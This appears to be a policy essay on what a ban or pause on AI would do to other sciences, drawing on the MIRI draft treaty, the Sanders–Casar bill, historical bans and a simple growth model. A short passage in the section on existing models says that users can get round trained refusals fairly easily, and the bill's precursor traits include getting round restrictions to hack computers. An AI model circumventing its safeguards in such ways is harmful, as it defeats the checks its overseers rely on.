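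Under a cap combined with research limits, other fields would keep the AI they have but lose most future general improvements. They could still develop specialised tools with existing methods, though nobody knows how much those methods could achieve. Scientists usually take years to work out what a new tool can do, so they would keep getting better at using AI after progress in building it stopped.

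### Limits on chips

Restrictions on chips would affect other fields the most, because the same machines do other scientific work. The MIRI draft would require any linked group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s to be in a registered facility open to inspection within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department could afford but most hobbyists could not. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among the systems covered, and many supercomputers run weather forecasts or physical simulations without machine learning.

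Those machines would remain legal, but inspectors could restrict how they operate. AI training works well with low-precision arithmetic, while many simulations need high precision, so inspectors could disable low-precision arithmetic at a climate centre with little effect on its older models. Slowing the connections between chips would do more harm, because a simulation running on hundreds of chips constantly exchanges data among them. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off.

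The treaty's governing council could also limit the number of AI chips produced each year, aiming to allow for replacements and modest growth in approved uses. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring of chip factories to have little effect on other products, because AI chips are easy to recognise by their large, fast memory.

That argument is weaker for their restrictions on chip research, which cover more efficient AI chips and any advance in manufacturing "AI-relevant" chips or components. Factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and smartphone processors. A better way to print smaller circuits would help both, so a strict reading could hold back consumer electronics and scientific computing. The technical body could permit some advances, but that would allow progress towards the more powerful AI hardware the treaty is meant to prevent.

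An even stricter option would be to stop making AI chips altogether. Scher and colleagues discuss this as a fallback if inspectors could not track new chips. Ending production would eventually take away existing tools as well as future ones, since models need chips to run and AI chips typically last only a few years.

Some American proposals would limit data centres without banning any kind of AI. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law. According to a forum summary, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data …*, the bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections. Landes reports that about 33 of some 45 local ballot measures in November 2026 restricted data centres, mostly because of electricity bills, noise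 and strain on infrastructure. Whether such limits affect other sciences depends on how they define an AI data centre and whether researchers rent computing from the same buildings.

### A ban on machine learning in general

None of these proposals would outlaw machine learning as a whole, but a loose legal definition of AI could come close to doing so. The MIRI draft defines AI as any computer system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning" or action in the world. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition. The draft's computing limits prevent most of the harm from this broad definition, because few ordinary programs need close to 10²² operations. A law that used the same definition without those limits would cover much everyday software.

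Governments might also widen a narrow ban that was failing. If researchers secretly kept improving their methods until a home computer could train a dangerous model, a limit on large data centres would no longer work.

A general ban would affect nearly all the research that Hao and colleagues counted, including work with old and simple methods. Hospitals would immediately lose programs that help read scans, and astronomers those that sort galaxy images. The harm from a training cap, by contrast, would build up as expected improvements failed to arrive.

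Lawmakers would also struggle to separate machine learning from statistics. Scientists have fitted lines to measurements for two centuries, and machine learning uses the same basic idea of adjusting a formula to match data. Any workable ban would have to exempt simple methods, so officials would have to decide which methods count as simple.

### Would people lose the AI they already use?

A law that restricts models by their capabilities can remove existing tools without banning machine learning. The Sanders–Casar bill appears to work this way. As quoted in Del Schlangen's critical article for Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns getting round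 restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors' announcement described current models as able to do both, so Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw models already in use.

Casar disagrees, and is quoted in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* as saying, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." The outcome would depend partly on what counts as greatly accelerating research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research. But Schlangen's literal reading is hard to dismiss, because the bill also covers systems that can "automate" AI research, whether or not they speed it up.

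The definition of superintelligence matters for the same reason, and the sponsors have described it in two ways. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both descriptions also cover any system able to disempower humanity. A ban on AI that exceeds human abilities is less likely than a ban on AI that matches them to cover models scientists already use.

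It would be hard to remove a model's ability to do AI research while keeping it useful to other fields. A model that can write code, find errors and plan experiments for an AI company can do the same for an astronomer. Developers can train models to refuse certain requests, but Scher and colleagues note that users can get round such refusals fairly easily. Even a model that refuses to do AI research may still have the "capacity" to do it, which is what the bill restricts.

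The bill was still in committee in November. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) had described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Astronomers could keep their coding assistants if that bill prohibited only the use of AI for this purpose, but they might have to give them up if it prohibited every model capable of it.

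## What do these cases tell us about an AI ban?

People on both sides of the debate about stopping AI cite past bans. Those who think the rest of society would manage well enough point to American nuclear power, and those who expect serious harm often point to Ottoman printing. Most are arguing about society as a whole, so their examples are not always relevant to what would happen to neighbouring fields.

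### Why a ban might change little else

The 2023 essay on muddling along from AI Impacts makes the optimistic case with a thought experiment. Imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state, because nuclear energy was supposed to be the power of the future. None of these things happened. The argument then runs as follows:

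1. Regulation has stopped progress in single industries for decades, as it did in American nuclear power.
2. Restrictions in the leading country can be enough, because a cluster of innovators that regulation destroys rarely re-forms abroad.
3. Meanwhile other industries kept innovating, and ordinary institutions enforced the restrictions without a police state.
4. AI differs from earlier technologies, but not enough to make regulation impossible. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and training a leading model takes expensive equipment that governments can track.
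5. A lasting ban could therefore stifle AI while the rest of society carried on much as before.

AI Impacts presents this as an intuition that history makes plausible, and nuclear power is enough to support that modest claim. American society carried on and other industries kept advancing, but they may have advanced more slowly than they would have with cheap nuclear power. AI Impacts accepts that economic growth probably suffered.

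The essay also argues that people who work in technology overrate its importance, since the information sector produces only 5.5 per cent of American output. But a sector's share of output is a poor guide to how much other fields depend on it. Electricity companies also produce a small share, yet few industries could operate without them.

Another weakness is that the essay mostly lists technologies that somebody managed to stop. Two of its cases are mixed. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them, and the Soviet Union developed biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. But the essay leaves out clear failures, such as the American prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s. Including them would make a lasting AI ban look harder to enforce, though it would not change the estimate of what a successful ban would do to other fields.

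### Stagnation without AI

The blogger Scott Alexander is much more pessimistic about a future without AI. In a passage quoted by AI Impacts, he puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, but thinks that without AI there is more than a 50 per cent chance that within a century humanity will be dead or "careening towards Venezuela". He fears engineered diseases, economic stagnation, authoritarian politics and falling birth rates. He normally worries little about the slower problems, because he expects new technology to transform society before they become critical. But he thinks only AI and genetic enhancement could do this, and governments might ban both.

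AI Impacts replies that these problems are real but that the chance of them causing disaster is far below 50 per cent. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from biological threats over the next century. The two figures measure different things, since Alexander's 50 per cent also covers a severe decline that people survive. Alexander's figure is still hard to defend, because he gives no calculation for it.

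The history of bans can hardly settle this disagreement. Alexander claims that society needs AI to escape troubles it already faces, not that an AI ban would damage biology or physics. Those troubles could arrive even if every neighbouring science stayed healthy.

Tokugawa Japan is the closest historical parallel, because it still had matchlock guns when foreign warships arrived in the 1850s. It then rearmed within a few years by copying and buying foreign weapons. If only one country gave up AI, it could catch up by importing it, but under a worldwide ban there would be nobody to import it from.

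### Fifty years or a thousand

Barnett (2023) argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a lasting ban is a real possibility and would probably do more harm than good. He gives a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date will delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might not intend such a long delay at first. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different species, but the 1958 pause in above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

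Barnett doubts that existing institutions could maintain such a ban for more than a few decades. He compares the task to fighting tax havens, which survive because any country can profit by refusing to cooperate. A country that developed advanced AI while others abstained might profit far more.

Enforcement would also become harder as computing became cheaper. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so a ban that made hardware about ten times as expensive might lose its effect within a decade. Barnett also suggests that 10²⁴ operations, the cap proposed in MIRI's draft treaty, could eventually be enough to train a system as capable as a person. Stopping training methods from improving would mean policing small experiments and published ideas. He concludes that a very long ban would plausibly require a global police state.

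AI Impacts answers that progress in training methods would slow dramatically once money and talent left the field. The same reasoning applies to chips, because manufacturers pay for new factories out of their sales, and a ban would remove some of their largest customers. This slowdown would make a ban easier to maintain, which is a good reply to Barnett's point about enforcement. But it would also make work more expensive in neighbouring fields such as climate science and astronomy, which rely on the same fall in chip prices.

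AI Impacts reports Barnett's view that a regulatory ratchet within existing institutions might hold AI back for 50 years, but that a 1,000-year delay would require something more dramatic. It agrees that most of its evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years, and considers that evidence useful for judging a 100-year pause but much less useful for a 1,000-year one. But it doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation, because any institution has to persuade each new generation to keep it.

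The Ming sea ban, Tokugawa gun controls and the Roman Index lasted for about two centuries or more, but none was strict throughout. They show that a law can survive for centuries, but they provide little evidence about how centuries of strict enforcement would affect other fields.

If Barnett is right about the police state, enforcing the ban could harm science more than losing AI would. The Soviet campaign against genetics spread to physiology and the study of cells once the party had taken control of biology. Barnett also fears that people living under such a regime for centuries might come to see a halt in technological progress as natural and desirable. He considers this unlikely, and it goes well beyond anything in the historical record.

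### The printing press as a warning

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, often compares restrictions on AI with resistance to printing. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he told a Paris trade fair in June 2026 that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist the printing press. He called blocking AI on the grounds that it is dangerous "medieval obscurantist". TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he made the same comparison when he criticised the United States for keeping two Anthropic models from foreigners.

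Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, used the Ottoman ban on printing as an example in an interview reported by Fortune (2023). He said that the Middle East "banned it for 200 years" after calligraphers complained to the sultan.

Al Olama argues that the ban worked and harmed the region, while LeCun stresses that printing brought mass literacy and the Enlightenment despite the resistance. If the resistance failed, the story cannot show what harm a successful ban would do. To support Al Olama's account, historians would still have to find the edicts, and weak demand may explain much of what he attributes to regulation.

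Catholic censorship is better evidence for LeCun, because it actually happened, researchers have estimated its effects, and it fits his argument more closely. In a speech at a United Nations event, transcribed by Belshaw (2026) in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he defended wide access to AI, arguing that it gives people access to human knowledge. He thinks language models spread knowledge much more than they create it. If so, a law that withdrew existing models would resemble removing books from shops. A cap on new training runs is less like censorship, because it would leave today's models in use.

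McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI regulation* (2025) describes research on the regulation of printing in England by Ali Ekber Cinar, a doctoral candidate in law. He found that only people with both money and a direct connection to printing could effectively influence its regulation, and that preventing censorship and monopoly required involving many different groups. Under an AI ban, scientists who use AI but do not build it could likewise have little influence over exemptions.

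### Restraint that nobody remembers

Matthijs Maas argues in his Verfassungsblog essay that people underestimate how often societies give up promising technologies. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet, and several countries gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust.

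Cases of lasting restraint are easy to miss because unbuilt technologies leave little trace. They are also misread. When a government abandons a technology because of its risks, people later assume that it would never have worked, since the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas concludes that lasting restraint is more feasible than it looks.

Maas is probably right about that, but a longer list of abandoned technologies would not tell us much about neighbouring fields. No hospital or factory relied on radioactive dust weapons, so giving them up did little harm to other fields. OGAS, the proposed Soviet national computer network, might be more informative because it could have had many users, but nobody can observe the research it would have made possible. Some cases are also weaker than they look, such as the supposed firearms ban in Tokugawa Japan, which is on Maas's list.

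Maas also warned in 2022 that several features that made restraint easier in the past were absent or weaker in AI. Governments and companies have more readily given up technologies that took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. Public dislike of AI may have grown since 2022, but AI now has far more uses. These uses make AI harder to give up, and they also mean that more people outside the field would notice its absence.

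### How well the precedents hold up

The table compares the examples from this debate with two others that researchers have measured more carefully.

| Precedent | Does the usual story hold up? | Has anyone measured the effect on neighbouring fields? | Was the target a general-purpose technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear power | Partly; regulation raised costs, but weak demand also reduced orders | Partly, without separating regulation from other causes | No |
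| Zheng He's fleets | The court stopped them, but this did not delay European colonialism | No | No |
| Break-up of the Bell System | Yes, but it was an antitrust case, not a technology ban | No | No; the law targeted a monopoly |
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | No; guns stayed common under licence | No | No |
| Ottoman printing | Doubtful; no edict survives | No | Yes |
| Catholic censorship | Yes, although critics exaggerate the Church's hostility to science | Yes, for scholarship and science as a whole | Printing was, but the Church restricted books, not the press itself |
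| American stem-cell funding | Yes | Yes, for research that built on the first discoveries | No |

None of these cases combines an effective ban on a general-purpose technology with a measured effect on neighbouring fields, though Catholic censorship comes closest. The best-known warning is based on a ban that may never have existed, and the optimistic argument relies mainly on nuclear power, which had fewer uses than AI.

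### Five differences that matter

An AI ban would differ from the historical cases in ways that could make its spillovers larger or smaller. The most important differences are in how widely people used the technology, whether the ban covered research, whether other countries still allowed the technology, what substitutes existed and how long the restriction lasted.

| Case | Breadth of use | Research banned? | Other countries open? | Substitutes or other work | Duration |
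|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Narrow | No | Yes, but Japan limited contact | Tools, swords, fireworks | About 250 years |
| Ming sea ban | Wide in coastal trade | No | Yes | Smuggling, navy and tribute ships | 196 years |
| Catholic censorship | Very wide | Some ideas | Yes | Safer subjects | About 400 years |
| American nuclear power | Moderate | No | Yes | Other fuels, research reactors | Since the 1970s |
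| American stem-cell funding | Narrow | No | Yes | Private and state money, later iPS cells | Under 8 years |
| Soviet genetics | Wide in biology | Yes | Yes, but few scientists could leave | Disguised plant breeding, posts in physics institutes | About 16 years |
| Psychedelics | Narrow | No, but licences were hard to get | Mostly not | Other drugs | Since about 1970 |
| Aviation in Japan | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Railways, car-making | About 7 years |
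| Worldwide AI ban | Very wide | Depends on its scope | No | Existing models, older methods | Decades or longer |

Nuclear power is a weak guide to AI because AI has a wider range of uses. A chemist in 1980 could do nearly all her work without a reactor, and her laboratory's electricity could come from coal instead. A chemist today may use AI to search papers, write code and predict how molecules behave, so a ban could affect her work in several ways.

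Banning research does more harm when neighbouring fields need the forbidden knowledge, as Soviet medicine needed genetics. An AI ban would resemble the Soviet ban on genetics if it covered general training methods, because biologists and weather forecasters use those methods too. It would be more like the ban on aviation in occupied Japan if it covered only the largest systems and left people free to apply their skills elsewhere.

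Scientists may have better substitutes under an AI ban than they had under earlier technology bans. Under a training cap, they would keep today's models, along with statistics, simulation and older forms of machine learning. These would become less adequate over time if the problems grew harder and the tools did not improve.

### No foreign laboratories to rely on

Work in other countries softened the effects of nearly all the earlier restrictions. When the United States limited stem-cell funding, American scientists could work with foreign partners and read results from foreign laboratories. Chinese merchants traded from foreign ports during the sea ban, and scientists in Protestant cities continued to produce work that Catholic scholars could sometimes obtain. Even reactor builders could hope for orders from abroad.

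A worldwide AI ban would remove this option. American stem-cell researchers could also turn to donors and state governments, because only federal funding had changed. Private money would not help if AI development itself were banned. The mild long-term effect of the stem-cell limits is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effect of a global AI ban.

Of these cases, the drug conventions come closest to a worldwide restriction. Stricter clinical trials also contributed to the long gap in psychedelic research, but the case still suggests that research recovers slowly when scientists cannot easily continue it elsewhere.

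AI Impacts argues that countries that flout international rules rarely attract innovators. If so, a ban could stop most of the banned research even if only the leading research countries agreed to it. Barnett, however, would expect some country to defect because the rewards would be so large. Neighbouring sciences might benefit from the defection, but the ban would have failed in its main purpose.

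Foreign progress also pushes governments to abandon a ban. Foreign warships gave Japan an urgent reason to modernise its weapons, and Soviet scientists could point to discoveries abroad when they defended genetics. Under a worldwide ban, no country would fall behind another, so the harm would be less visible and the ban might last longer. Researchers would also have no unrestricted country for comparison, so they could not use the method behind the best estimates for stem cells and Catholic cities.

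### How a small annual loss builds up

The effect of a ban depends heavily on how long it lasts and on what can replace AI. Suppose that a scientific field advances by 4 per cent a year and that AI contributes 1 percentage point of this. If a ban removes that point but other methods replace half of it, the field advances by 3.5 per cent a year.

If g is the field's normal growth rate, s the share of growth that comes from AI, r the share of the loss that other methods replace, and t the number of years, the field's level compared with its counterfactual is:

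[(1 + g − g × s × (1 − r)) / (1 + g)]^t

With these figures, after 50 years the field reaches (1.035/1.04)⁵⁰, or about 79 per cent, of the level it would have reached without the ban. After 200 years it reaches 38 per cent. The table shows the results for different values of the share that other methods replace.

| Share of the loss replaced | Growth under the ban | Level after 50 years | Level after 200 years | Years needed to reach the level otherwise reached in 50 |
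|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 62% | 14% | 66 |
| 25% | 3.25% | 70% | 24% | 61 |
| 50% | 3.5% | 79% | 38% | 57 |
| 75% | 3.75% | 89% | 62% | 53 |
| All | 4.0% | 100% | 100% | 50 |

People living through this ban would still see their field advance. With half of the loss replaced, it would grow to 5.6 times its original level in 50 years, compared with 7.1 times without the ban. An observer who saw only the growth might conclude, like the person from 1978 looking back in 2023, that nothing terrible had happened. That would be correct, but the field would also have lost a fifth of what it could have achieved.

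The same loss seems less alarming when expressed as a delay. The field would be about 7 years late in reaching the level it could have reached in 50 years, and about 28 years late in reaching its 200-year level. Whether that is tolerable depends on the field. A 7-year delay in astronomy might harm nobody, but in cancer treatment people would die because of it.

In the same example, a worldwide ban could hold the field back further. Suppose half of the replacement would have come from laboratories in countries without a ban. If those countries joined the ban, the share replaced would fall from 50 to 25 per cent. After 50 years, the field would be at 70 per cent of the level it would have reached without any ban, instead of 79 per cent.

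The share of the loss that scientists replace could change over time. If they replaced nothing for ten years and everything afterwards, the field would fall to 91 per cent of its counterfactual level and then stay there. American stem-cell research roughly followed this pattern, with a sharp early loss and a later recovery. Displaced AI researchers could also more than make up for the missing tools in the fields they joined, as some aircraft engineers may have done for Japan's railways. If they replaced 125 per cent of the loss, the field would be 13 per cent above its counterfactual level after 50 years.

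The biggest uncertainty is how much AI would have contributed without a ban. The example assumes that its contribution stays at 1 percentage point, but Barnett cites economic models in which AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer. If AI would have raised the field's growth to 8 per cent a year and the ban held it at 3.5 per cent, then after 50 years the field would be at 12 per cent of the level it would have reached without the ban. Nobody has measured AI's contribution to scientific growth well enough to choose between these assumptions, and we cannot estimate it from past bans, because none of them stopped a technology that was expected to speed up research in nearly every field.
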